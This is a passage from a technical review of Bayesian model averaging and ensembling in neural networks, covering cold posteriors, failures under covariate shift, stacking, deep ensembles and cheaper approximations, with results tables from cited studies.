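Most of the evidence that priors matter comes from sampling, which many practitioners find too slow. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied faster approximations. They used three image sets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10), seven approximation methods and four prior shapes, three of them with heavier tails than a bell curve. They tried temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001, with three random seeds for each combination, and left out augmentation to keep it from affecting the results.

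The shape of the prior made little difference. For a given method and image set, the accuracy curves for different priors nearly overlapped. The approximation method mattered much more:

| Method | Effect of lowering the temperature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two variational methods, which fit a separate bell curve to each weight | Clear improvement | Lowest, even at the best temperature |
| Linearised Laplace approximation | Varied | Slightly higher than the variational methods |
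| Two methods that train several networks and push their weights apart | Little change | Often matched or beat one trained network |
| Two methods that push the networks' predictions apart | Slight improvement | Often matched or beat one trained network |

These results are evidence that approximation error is one cause of the effect in Bayesian methods that use little compute. Cheng and colleagues cite a related 2026 finding that variational methods of this kind can overestimate the variance of predictions, an error that sharpening partly corrects. When such a method does badly at T = 1, the cause may be the approximation rather than the exact Bayesian average.

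The study is weaker evidence against the prior as a cause, because Cheng and colleagues fixed the width of each prior and tested only simple shapes. They caution that more structured priors could behave differently. A crude approximation may also hide differences between priors that a good sampler would reveal. The experiments did not test label noise or augmentation, so they neither support nor rule out those explanations for the earlier results.

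### Does a tuned average still have a justification?

Wenzel and colleagues found that averaging over the ordinary posterior lowered accuracy, while averaging over a sharpened one could raise it above that of a single trained network. This is stronger evidence against the assumed model than against averaging. Aitchison provides further evidence by training single ResNet-18 networks, without averaging, and giving the likelihood extra weight. Performance improved greatly as that weight increased, so the problem in that experiment was the balance between prior and likelihood.

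Still, someone could object that tuning the temperature removes the average's theoretical justification. The proof that the Bayesian average is the best guess assumes a correct model and a posterior at T = 1. If a researcher tries several temperatures and keeps the one that predicts best, the proof no longer explains why the result is good.

Wilson and Izmailov replied in 2020 that a sharpened posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model, and the thesis on cold posteriors also concludes that changing T amounts to choosing another prior and likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues objected that the sharpened likelihood isn't a proper probability distribution. For example, if a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, squaring them gives 0.36 and 0.16, which add to 0.52. The missing 0.48 has to go to a third outcome that never occurs, which Wenzel and colleagues consider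 un-Bayesian.

In Aitchison's model, this outcome represents disagreement between labelers. If two people label the image independently with those probabilities, they disagree 48% of the time, and when they do, the curators leave the image out of the data set. This interpretation is less plausible at very low temperatures. Curation alone would explain the T = 0.001 that worked best for Kapoor and colleagues only if 1,000 people had to agree on every image. Aitchison warns that a need for very strong sharpening may indicate problems with the prior or the sampling, which researchers should fix directly.

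Another reply, which Kapoor and colleagues take from Wilson and Izmailov, is that no realistic model is exactly right, so there is no reason to expect T = 1 to be best. This is reasonable, but anyone who makes this reply accepts part of the objection. The evidence for a tuned average is its performance on held-out data, as it is for a tuned weight penalty or a deep ensemble. Comparing it with a single network is then fair only if the researcher tunes that network equally carefully.

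The guarantee that averaging never raises log loss above the members' average survives at any temperature, but it doesn't extend to accuracy.

The objection matters more for some tasks than for others. The near-exact average on IMDB needed no sharpening. On images, practitioners usually want augmentation because it raises accuracy, but they don't yet have a practical likelihood that counts the altered copies correctly. So they must choose the temperature by trial or, as Kapoor and colleagues did, adjust the model's assumptions about label noise.

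## Does averaging help when the data shift or the model is wrong?

Averaging ought to help most on unfamiliar inputs, because that is where parameter settings that fit the training data disagree most. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with the networks they had sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on CIFAR-10. They used a version of the test set in which 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, degrade the images at five intensities. The near-exact average lost its whole advantage over one trained network:

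| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| HMC average | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| Ensemble of 50 trained networks | 88.49% | 76.99% |
| Sampler using small batches | 89.32% | 78.80% |

When the images were heavily corrupted, the HMC average did worse than the single network. Poor sampling probably doesn't explain this, because the crudest small-batch sampler did best. Two others, which were more elaborate and matched HMC's predictions on the corrupted images more closely, scored lower, at 76.43% and 73.42%.

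The HMC average's answers on corrupted images were no better than a single network's, but its uncertainty was still a useful warning that an image was unfamiliar. Given one CIFAR-10 test image and one photograph of a house number, the HMC average was less confident about the house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble.

### A pixel that was always black

A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), traced the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain. (Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and answers the same.) In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are black (value 0) in every training image. The network's first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weight on such a pixel never affects a training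 prediction, and the likelihood is the same whatever the weight is. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior.

Each sampled network therefore has a random value for that weight. Ordinary training minimises the same loss, but the only term that affects this weight is the penalty on large weights, which pushes it to zero. The difference affects predictions only when the pixel is bright in a test image.

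Suppose a hidden unit receives 1 from the rest of the image, plus the weight w times the pixel's brightness. The unit passes on positive values and blocks negative ones. The logit of class A is 1.25 minus the unit's output. While the pixel is black, the logit is 0.25 and A has a probability of 56%. Now let the brightness be 1:

- The trained network has w = 0, so it still gives A a probability of 56%.
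- A sampled network with w = 3 has an output of 4 and gives A a probability of 6%.
- A sampled network with w = −3 blocks its negative input, so its output is 0 and it gives A a probability of 78%.

If the prior for w is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 3, the average probability of A is 47%. The Bayesian average switches to B because of a pixel that the trained network ignores. Positive and negative weights don't cancel, because the unit's output can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. They would cancel in a model that is linear in its parameters, and Izmailov and colleagues show that such models don't have this problem.

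The example's standard deviation of 3 would be large for one pixel, but small contributions from many pixels can add up to it. In the follow-up's MNIST experiments, the bell-curve prior had a variance of 1/100, and one of the corruptions was noise with standard deviation 3. A hundred always-black pixels would contribute random input with a variance of about 100 × 9 × 1/100 = 9, which is a standard deviation of 3, as in the example.

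### Pixels that always vary together

Always-black pixels are easy to remove, but the same thing happens whenever the training inputs obey an exact linear relation. If two neighbouring pixels with weights w₁ and w₂ are equal in every training image, they contribute (w₁ + w₂) times their shared brightness. The data can then determine the sum of the weights but not their difference, which stays as random as it was under the prior. When noise makes the two pixels unequal, the prediction also depends on that difference.

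Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the whole image, so a black border alone does little harm. They are still vulnerable if the small patches that the first layer processes satisfy a linear relation.

This explains why the type of corruption matters. Noise tends to break linear relations between pixels, while shifting or rotating an image tends to preserve them. The Bayesian average did badly on noise and was most competitive on shifted, rotated, scaled or sheared images. The researchers also tested the mechanism directly by adding noise to MNIST images only along chosen directions. The noise hurt the average but hardly affected the trained network when added along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most.

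The losses can be large. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-20 average was right 44% of the time, while a single trained network was right 69% of the time. On MNIST digits with added fog or altered brightness, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%. On photographs of house numbers, averages of convolutional networks trained on MNIST scored nearly 20 points below a single trained network. But on STL-10, a different collection of photographs that shares nine of CIFAR-10's classes, the average still beat the single network, though not the ensemble.

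A deep ensemble avoids the problem because the weight penalty pushes the weights that the training data don't inform towards zero in every member. Without the penalty, these weights would stay at their random starting values and add randomness to each member's predictions on the shifted data, much as random weights do in a posterior sample.

### Correcting the prior

Since the posterior copies the prior in these directions, Izmailov and colleagues changed the prior. They gave the first layer's weights a bell curve with covariance

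αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs never vary, Σ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only ε. The sampled weights then stay close to zero in that direction, as trained weights do. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

With this prior, the average improved under most corruptions and became competitive with deep ensembles. It still did worse than one trained network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed a second special prior. Standard priors with heavier tails did not solve the problem. Sharpening the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 improved results under some kinds of noise but worsened them under other corruptions, and the overall improvement was only slight.

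The new prior also doesn't help when the misleading inputs do vary in training. In one test, ten pixels revealed the class of every training image but not of the test images. A single convolutional network scored 48.6%, the ordinary Bayesian average 64.3%, the average with the new prior 64.4% and a deep ensemble 73.0%. One likely reason averaging improved so much on a single network here is that the sampled networks relied on the misleading pixels to different degrees, whereas corrupted border pixels disturb all of them.

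The researchers had enough computing power to run HMC only on small models, and they took the ResNet-20 results from the earlier study. But their explanation does not depend on the size of the network, and they expect it to apply to deeper ones. It also suggests that averaging may do badly with very little training data, and they found cases where it did. A small sample is more likely to leave some combination of inputs constant by chance.

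### Cheaper averages on corrupted images

Most practitioners use approximations, which may not share the weakness of the near-exact average. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared many of them, first on corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

| Corruption intensity | One network | Dropout at test time | Variational inference | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 92.7% | 89.8% | 94.4% |
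| 1 | 87.2% | 87.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 77.7% | 73.5% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% | 73.3% |

The ensemble's advantage over one network grew from 1.9 points on clean images to 4.4 on the most corrupted ones. Averaging over dropout helped slightly on clean images but lost six points on the most corrupted ones. Even an ensemble of dropout networks, at 66.6%, did worse than one ordinary network on those images.

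The table shows that a method can match ordinary training on familiar images but do much worse on corrupted ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the methods in the table change how a network trains as well as how it predicts.

### Shifts that occur in practice

Artificial corruption may not resemble the changes a network encounters in use. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. For example, the test photographs of wild animals come from new camera locations, and the test product reviews come from new reviewers. For all but one task, they started with networks that others had already trained on related data and adjusted them to the task.

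Several tasks score the group on which the network does worst, because a shift can harm a small group without changing the overall average much. The variational method below keeps a distribution over only the last layer's weights:

| Task and measure | One network | Deep ensemble | Variational last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera locations, all photographs | 70.8% | 75.2% | 71.8% |
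| Land use in satellite images from new years, worst region | 31.0% | 34.2% | 30.6% |
| Genetic treatments of cells in new experiments, all images | 8.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 42.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% |
| Star ratings by new reviewers, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 45.3% | 45.3% | 52.7% |

The cell task has 1,139 classes, so 12.2% accuracy is far better than guessing. In the remaining task, estimating wealth in African regions from satellite images, the methods performed too similarly to rank.

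Ensembles clearly raised accuracy on all three image classification tasks, even though their members started from the same pre-trained network and at first differed only in the last layer. They did not raise accuracy on the two text tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started so close together that they all ended at the same solution. If so, their predictions were nearly identical, and averaging them could not help much. Both text tasks used the same pre-trained network, DistilBERT, so the result may not hold for other networks.

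The variational method has the opposite pattern, with large gains on text and a large loss on cells. The gains probably don't come from better handling of the shift, because overall accuracy also rose on reviews by familiar reviewers, from 67.8% to 73.0%. The method may simply train this network better. Weakening the weight penalty in ordinary training on the toxic comments recovered only part of the gain. On reviews by new reviewers, the variational method improved the answers but made the confidence less realistic, with a calibration error of 15.4%, compared with 6.7% for the single network.

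The Laplace approximation also failed on some tasks. In the worst satellite region its accuracy was 21.2%, almost ten percentage points below that of the single network it was built around. Using 1,000 samples instead of ten raised its accuracy only to 24.3%.

### When no single model is right

Under covariate shift, the Bayesian average can predict badly because the posterior stays too wide in some directions. When the model is wrong, the posterior can become too narrow, because with enough data its weight concentrates on one candidate even if a combination would predict better.

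*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) gives an example with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each candidate model uses only one circle and labels every point inside it "o". A majority vote of the three models is always right. The Bayesian average starts near this equal vote, but as data accumulate it shifts its weight to the model that makes the fewest mistakes, so its accuracy falls. Any difference in the models' error rates, however small, is enough to cause this.

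The collapse can happen quickly. Suppose each model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.8. Each extra mistake then divides a model's weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If one circle makes 190 mistakes on 1,000 examples and another makes 200, the first gets 4¹⁰ (about a million) times the weight of the second.

When two models differ by ten mistakes in 1,000, the difference may be chance, but Bayesian averaging gives nearly all the weight to the model with fewer mistakes. This may help explain why *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* (Domingos, 2000) found consistently higher error rates for Bayesian averaging than for other ways of combining classifiers. Domingos attributed the higher error rates to a marked tendency to overfit. Minka replied that the results were unsurprising. He argued that Domingos had used the method for a purpose it was not designed for, and that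 a mismatch between the models and the data might explain all the poor results.

The two accounts are compatible. A lead of ten mistakes would be good evidence for a candidate if one of the candidates had produced all the data, but it is little help in choosing which to rely on for the next input when all of them are wrong.

### Why the posterior ignores the value of a mixture

The spread, defined earlier as the members' average loss minus the loss of their average, shows what goes wrong. Let Lᵢ be the total log loss of model i on the training data, and let πᵢ be its prior weight. Of all possible sets of weights qᵢ that add up to 1, the posterior weights are the ones that minimise

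Σ qᵢLᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/πᵢ)

The first term is the members' average loss, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Neither includes the spread, so the posterior does not favour combinations of models whose errors offset each other. As data accumulate, the differences between the losses usually grow, but the penalty for putting all the weight on model i never exceeds ln(1/πᵢ), so the minimum eventually puts almost all the weight on the model with the lowest loss.

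Raising the temperature only delays this. At T = 10, the weight ratio in the circle example falls from about a million to about 4, but with ten times as much data and the same error rates, it returns to about a million.

Izmailov and colleagues cite Domingos, Minka and Masegosa's 2019 paper *Learning under model misspecification* as work on this kind of failure, but say their own finding is different. Ordinary training found a solution that was robust to the corruptions, so their networks could represent a good one.

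The collapse is probably most serious when someone averages a short list of simple models. A large network could learn the region where at least two circles overlap, so a single parameter setting could make the same predictions as the vote. With typical amounts of data, a network's posterior also still covers many different functions.

### Choosing weights by held-out predictions

Stacking is a way of combining models that judges the mixture itself. It has four steps:

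1. Set aside part of the training data, fit every model to the rest, and record its predictions for the part set aside.
2. Repeat with other parts until every example has a prediction from models that did not train on it.
3. Find the weights, usually non-negative and adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of these predictions has the lowest loss.
4. Refit the models to all the data and combine them with those weights.

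Suppose there are two classes and two kinds of input. Model 1 gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the first kind and 0.2 on the second, and model 2 does the reverse. The data contain 510 examples of the first kind and 490 of the second. For simplicity, assume that refitting doesn't change the models.

The posterior favours model 1 by a factor of 4.5²⁰, or more than ten trillion, so the Bayesian average is almost identical to model 1. If new inputs are equally likely to be of either kind, the average predicts the right class half the time and has a log loss of 0.86. Stacking gives model 1 a weight of 52%. The stacked mixture gives the true class a probability of 0.56 or 0.54, depending on the kind of input, so it always predicts the right class, and its log loss is 0.60.

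Minka points out that the remedy can itself be Bayesian. One can put a prior on the weights of the combination and average over them, instead of asking which model produced the data. In the circle example, averaging over the weights converges to the equal vote.

The blog post *(This is not by Andrew)* (2017) recommends stacking for another reason. A model's posterior weight depends on how well it predicts the data on average over its entire prior, including parameter values that nobody takes seriously. If the data support only a range of width 1 for some parameter, widening a flat prior on it from 10 to 1,000 leaves the fitted model's predictions almost unchanged but divides the model's weight by 100. This matters when averaging over different network designs. Within a single design, the average over the prior cancels out of the posterior over parameter values.

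Stacking requires fitting each model several times, which takes a lot of computation for large networks, and the weights it gives the models are unreliable when there is little held-out data. It also doesn't protect against covariate shift. The held-out examples come from the same source as the rest, so a pixel that is black in every training image is also black in the held-out ones.

### Averaging or one compact explanation

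King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, discusses the same choice for machines that do scientific research. He distinguishes "M-closed" problems, in which one of the candidate models produced the data, from "M-open" ones, in which every candidate may be wrong. He argues that science is generally M-open, so a high posterior probability may mean only that a theory is the least wrong candidate. A machine should also check whether its favoured theory fits the data in absolute terms. He notes that stacking can do better than Bayesian weights when the only goal is prediction.

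But King thinks science needs more than a good mixture: it needs explicit theories that people can inspect and test. To find them, he suggests minimum message length, which scores a theory by adding the number of bits needed to state it to the number needed to describe the data using it. Lower scores are better. A theory that takes 20 bits to state and 100 to describe the data scores 120, so it beats a more detailed theory that takes 60 and 61 bits and scores 121.

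Choosing the shortest message and averaging can use the same weights differently. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight and one theory is one bit longer than the other, the shorter theory has a weight of two thirds and the longer one a third. Choosing the shortest message discards the longer theory, while averaging gives it a third of the weight in every prediction. King proposes doing both, with stacking for predictions and the shortest messages as candidate laws for further experiments.

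Keeping the two jobs separate seems sensible, partly because a real search may not find the shortest message. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* constructs a case in which a learner accepts any explanation within a fixed number of bits of the best. The true sequence is all zeros, and each false explanation predicts it perfectly except at a few moments, when it treats the next symbol as a coin flip. The learner can select a false explanation at those moments. Each such prediction makes that explanation's message one bit longer relative to the truth's, so each extra bit of tolerance allows roughly one more mistake with that explanation.

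## How much accuracy do ensembles and cheaper approximations add?

Few practitioners run near-exact samplers or stack several models. Those who average usually train a few networks separately or draw many variations of one trained network. Researchers have tested both approaches on networks much larger than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can handle, and the two approaches differ greatly in how many wrong answers they correct.

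### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks with equal weight. Each network starts from its own random parameters and trains on the whole training set in its own random order.

The idea for deep ensembles came from the bootstrap, an older method that trains each member on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so each member has less to learn from. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, report that ensembles whose members differ only in their random starting parameters work well enough in practice, and that resampling can make the ensemble worse.

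Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, measured the gain on a large scale. They trained more than 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 on ImageNet, a collection of roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The accuracies for some of their designs were:

| Images and network | One network | 5 networks | 10 networks | 100 networks |
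|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94.17% | 95.21% | 95.43% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.30% | 96.89% | 96.99% | 97.17% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 74.56% | 78.40% | 79.21% | 80.12% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.69% | 83.45% | 83.83% | 84.23% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.14% | 78.81% | 79.10% | 79.37% (50 networks) |

Ensembles of five networks made between 11% and 22% fewer errors than a single network across all nine combinations of image set and network design tested. In the table, they achieved between two thirds and five sixths of the largest ensemble's gain.

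These designs are now old, but the comparison is fairer to the single network than the HMC experiment on CIFAR-10 was. Ashukha and colleagues used data augmentation and trained for longer when they found the networks were underfitting, and ensembles still improved accuracy.

### Why different starts help

An ensemble can only correct a mistake if its members disagree. Fort and colleagues compared two sources of disagreement: retraining from a new random start and varying the weights of one trained network. They varied the weights by stepping in random directions, applying dropout, and drawing from two kinds of bell curve fitted to the weights the network passed through late in training.

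Networks trained from different starting points had weights almost at right angles to each other, and they gave different answers on many images. Variations of one network could also lie fairly far from it in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to its own.

Disagreement between networks is not enough to make an ensemble more accurate, since a damaged network also disagrees with the original. Suppose a network is right on 90% of images in ten classes. Changing its answers at random until it is right on 85% alters about 5.6% of them, mostly from right to wrong. A second network that is also 90% accurate but makes its errors independently would disagree with the first on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues used these two idealised cases as lower and upper limits on disagreement at a given accuracy. Separately trained networks did not reach the upper limit, but they combined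 accuracy and disagreement better than networks produced by any of the four kinds of variation. Their advantage was larger on harder images and with more powerful networks.

Fort and colleagues also gave networks trained on CIFAR-10 some photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured how far the predictions lay from their average, where zero means all were identical. This distance was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.155 for random steps from one network and 0.034 for the simpler bell curve.

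*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that training from different starting weights reliably leads to different basins, which are regions of low loss. A straight line through weight space from one basin to another crosses weights with high loss. Garipov and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between basins, but Fort and colleagues showed that the predictions change along such a path even though accuracy hardly changes.

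The random order of the training data also makes networks disagree, but less than their starting weights do. *How Good is a Single Basin?* cites a finding by Frankle and colleagues (2020) that networks that share the early part of training reach solutions connected by a straight line of low loss, even if they see the data in different orders afterwards. This is consistent with what Seligmann and colleagues suspected about their text tasks, that the ensemble members all ended at the same solution.

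### Networks that learn different features

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2020) proposed a theory of why an ensemble's members make different mistakes. The theory starts from the observation that an image often contains several features, each enough to classify it. For example, a car can be recognized by its wheels, headlights or windows, but a photograph from behind may not show the headlights.

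In their mathematical version, every class has two features. Most images contain both, but a share μ contain only one. A network with one hidden layer learns from these images by gradient descent:

1. By chance, the starting weights respond slightly more to one of a class's two features.
2. The response to that feature grows faster, and the network soon classifies every image that contains it.
3. The loss on those images is now close to zero, so they no longer push the network to learn the other feature.
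4. The few training images that contain only the other feature are not enough to teach it. The network memorises them from their random noise instead.

The network classifies every training image correctly but fails on about half of the new images that contain only one feature, so its error rate is about μ/2, or 10% if μ is 20%. Another network has roughly an even chance of learning the other feature. The chance that ten networks all learn the same one is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that averaging enough separately trained networks brings the error rate close to zero.

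Their experiments support this account. Training ten networks together by minimising the loss of their average gave a result little better than one network, while averaging ten separately trained networks clearly helped. The theory predicts this, because once any member has learned a feature, the shared loss falls and training does little to make the other members learn another. In another test, they used the internal signals of a trained image network as inputs for new networks. Removing some of these signals hardly changed the accuracy of single networks but reduced the gain from ensembling, as expected if the removal left fewer features to learn. Ensembling did not help on artificial data with bell-curve inputs, which lack this structure.

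The proof applies only to the constructed data, and real images do not come with a list of features. But if the theory is right, much of an ensemble's gain arises because training stops after a network has learned one of the two features, even though the data contain both and one network could use both. This differs from the Bayesian argument, in which averaging helps because the data do not determine which explanation is right.

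### Variations of one network

Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, so researchers have looked for ways to get different predictions with less computation. The Laplace approximation, dropout at test time and the usual form of variational inference, which fits a separate bell curve to each weight, all average over parameters near one solution.

SWAG also stays near one solution. It keeps training a network after the normal schedule, records the weights along the way, and fits a bell curve to them. The curve includes some of the correlations between weights, which the usual variational method ignores.

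Other methods are meant to reach several solutions in one long training run. Snapshot ensembling repeatedly raises the learning rate, which makes training take larger steps and can move the network out of its current basin. It then lowers the rate and saves the network at the end of each cycle. Cyclical Langevin sampling is similar, but it adds random noise near the end of each cycle and saves several networks per cycle.

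Ashukha and colleagues expressed the value of each method as the number of separately trained networks that would perform equally well. They based this score on log loss after temperature scaling, so a method gets no credit for improvements in confidence that a single network could also gain by rescaling. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, one draw | Accuracy, 100 draws | Number of networks it is worth |
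|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 80.69% | (the same) | 1.0 |
| Laplace approximation | 79.98% | 80.57% | 1.1 |
| Dropout at test time | 79.81% | 80.78% | 1.5 |
| Variational inference | 75.62% | 81.26% | 2.4 |
| SWAG | 79.55% | 82.92% | 6.0 |
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 78.58% | 83.71% | 18.8 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 76.99% | 83.93% | 20.0 |

Some methods score higher than their accuracy alone would justify. SWAG's 100 draws match an ensemble of six networks on log loss but are less accurate than an ensemble of five, at 83.45%. Cyclical sampling matches an ensemble of almost 19 networks on log loss but is slightly less accurate than an ensemble of ten.

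With variational inference, averaging predictions over 100 random draws of the weights raised accuracy by 5.6 points over a single draw, but by only 0.6 points over an ordinarily trained network. Most of the 5.6 points made up for accuracy lost by drawing the weights at random. Comparing an ensemble with its average member can therefore greatly overstate the benefit of averaging.

A single variational draw was less accurate than a trained network in all nine combinations of dataset and network design, and averaging five draws was still 0.9 points less accurate on the WideResNet for CIFAR-100. With the maximum number of draws (100, or 50 on ImageNet), the variational average was more accurate than the trained network in eight of the nine combinations, but never by more than 0.9 points. The Laplace approximation was less accurate than the trained network in five, by at most 0.3 points. Dropout,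 tested on four of the nine, never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

The variational method tends to underfit, so Ashukha and colleagues started it from a trained network and reduced the weight of the term that keeps the bell curves wide by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Reducing that weight is similar to sharpening the posterior, so the small gains are weak evidence about the ordinary posterior at T = 1.

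On ImageNet, 50 draws were equivalent to an ensemble of 1.0 separately trained networks for the Laplace approximation, 1.2 for variational inference and 4.2 for a snapshot ensemble. Variational inference raised accuracy from 76.14% to 76.33%, while an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks reached 79.37%.

Snapshot methods save computation in training but not in prediction. On the CIFAR images, they typically needed a fifth to a half as many training epochs as a deep ensemble of the same quality. But they could need up to 25 times as much computation for each prediction, because they average over many more networks.

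Ashukha and colleagues also got most of the 50-network ensemble's gain on ImageNet without varying the weights. They gave a single ResNet-50 fifty randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph and averaged its predictions, which raised accuracy from 76.14% to 78.94%. Averaging the predictions of 50 networks, each given a different copy, raised it to 80.61%. Some mistakes therefore come from how a network responds to one view of an object, and averaging over views can correct them without representing uncertainty about the parameters. Averaging over copies helped much less on the tiny CIFAR-100 images, where 100 copies raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 80.69% to 81.28%.

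### Sampling around several solutions

Wilson and Izmailov combined the two approaches in a method called MultiSWAG. They train several networks from different starting points, fit a SWAG bell curve around each, and average the predictions of networks drawn from all the curves. In their main tests, they drew 20 networks from each curve. They report that training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble, but prediction takes 20 times as long.

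On blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a lower log loss than a deep ensemble with the same number of trained networks, especially when the blur was strong. Replacing each bell curve with its centre also beat the deep ensemble, without extra computation at prediction time. Part of the improvement therefore came from finding a better setting within each basin rather than from averaging around it. Fort and colleagues found that local variation and different starts each improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different starts helped more, and combining the two worked best. On ImageNet, they found that the local methods added less when the individual networks had already reached better solutions.

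Wilson and Izmailov also used MultiSWAG to study double descent, in which test error falls as a network gets larger, then rises, then falls again. The rise usually comes near the size at which the network can just fit every training example. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, once with the original labels and once with 20% of the labels randomly reshuffled.

With ordinary training, the error rate rose and fell as expected, especially with the reshuffled labels. A single SWAG curve made the rise smaller. MultiSWAG removed it, and larger networks were more accurate throughout. Adding more separately trained networks steadily reduced the error.

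They had predicted this result. If the prior is reasonable, they argue, a more flexible model includes more possible explanations, and the average over them should not get worse. But the result may have another explanation. A network that can only just fit wrong labels probably has to distort its predictions to do so, and networks trained from different starting points may distort them differently. If so, any form of averaging would help. The comparison did not include a plain deep ensemble, so it doesn't show how much the bell curves contributed. Wilson and Izmailov also cite Nakkiran and colleagues (2020), who reduced double descent without averaging by carefully tuning a weight penalty.

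### Networks that output the average directly

Another way to avoid the integral over parameters is to train a prior-fitted network. Its designers write a program that generates artificial tables of data, each from a randomly chosen rule, and this program acts as the prior. During training, the network receives some rows of a table with their answers and one row without, and predicts the missing answer. The Bayesian average over all the rules that could have produced the table gives the lowest expected log loss, so training moves the network's output towards that average. The finished network can make predictions for a new table without further training.

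*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely prior-fitted networks match an average over sampled parameters. It uses a prior in which small neural networks with random weights produce the labels, which is simple enough to sample from. For each artificial task, it averages samples from 24 Markov chains. The prior-fitted network's log loss was only slightly worse than that of the sampled average. The remaining error was concentrated on a few inputs near the boundary between the two classes, where a small change in probability can change the answer. In tables with at least 1,024 examples, a tenth of the inputs accounted for more than 80% of this error.

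Two prior-fitted networks trained on different artificial tables approximate the same average slightly differently. On real tables, networks with 1.5 million parameters differed on the most probable class in 7.5% of cases, and networks with 9 million differed in 5.9%. After a point, adding more training tables helped little. An ensemble of these networks averages over their differences. Each member already averages over explanations of the table, so the ensemble addresses uncertainty about how training turned out.

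Hülskamp and colleagues tested ensembles on 30 real classification datasets, using eight networks per ensemble for the three smaller network sizes and four for the largest. The ensembles were more accurate than their average member at every network size and for every number of rows. When the networks received 1,000 rows, an ensemble of networks of one size was roughly as accurate as a single network of the next size up.

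They then trained eight full-size networks with 27.5 million parameters each, for about a quarter of the usual number of steps. On all 38 classification datasets in one collection, the ensemble gave the true answers a higher average log probability than its average member did. It also beat the best member, chosen afterwards, on 27 of them. In a larger collection, four networks achieved about 85% of the gain from eight.

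The effect on point predictions was small at this size. On 85 regression datasets, the typical error, scaled to be comparable across datasets, fell from 0.459 for the average member to 0.455 for the ensemble. The best single member reached 0.454. In classification, two members disagreed on only about 1% of answers on a typical dataset of the kind the prior covers. Voting can lower the error rate by at most the rate of disagreement, so averaging is unlikely to improve accuracy by much more than one percentage point on such datasets.

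The same study tested IVON, a newer variational method that learns a bell curve for each weight during training. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen et al., 2024) introduced IVON and reported that it matched or beat Adam, a standard training algorithm, on large networks such as ResNets and GPT-2, with almost the same amount of computation. This clearly improves on older variational methods, which often lost accuracy. But these results don't show that averaging caused the improvement, because adding noise to the weights during training can also lead to a better centre for the bell curve.

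Hülskamp and colleagues compared the centre with the average on 170 datasets:

| Parameters | Centre of the bell curve | One draw | Average of 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 80.73% | 80.35% | 80.72% |
| 2 million | 81.29% | 81.25% | 81.34% |
| 9 million | 81.69% | 81.53% | 81.73% |

Averaging changed accuracy by at most 0.05 points, and none of the changes from 64 draws was statistically significant. IVON avoided the large losses of earlier variational methods, but here its accuracy came from the parameters at the centre of the curve. Sampling around each member of a deep ensemble also added little. The best sampler tested improved the ensemble's average log probability by at most 0.42%, whereas the ensemble had already improved on its average member by 1.7% to 3.1%.

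### Is a deep ensemble a Bayesian average?

Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average. If they are right, these gains are evidence that Bayesian averaging improves accuracy in networks far too large for HMC. But Lakshminarayanan et al. and Wenzel et al. described deep ensembles as non-Bayesian.

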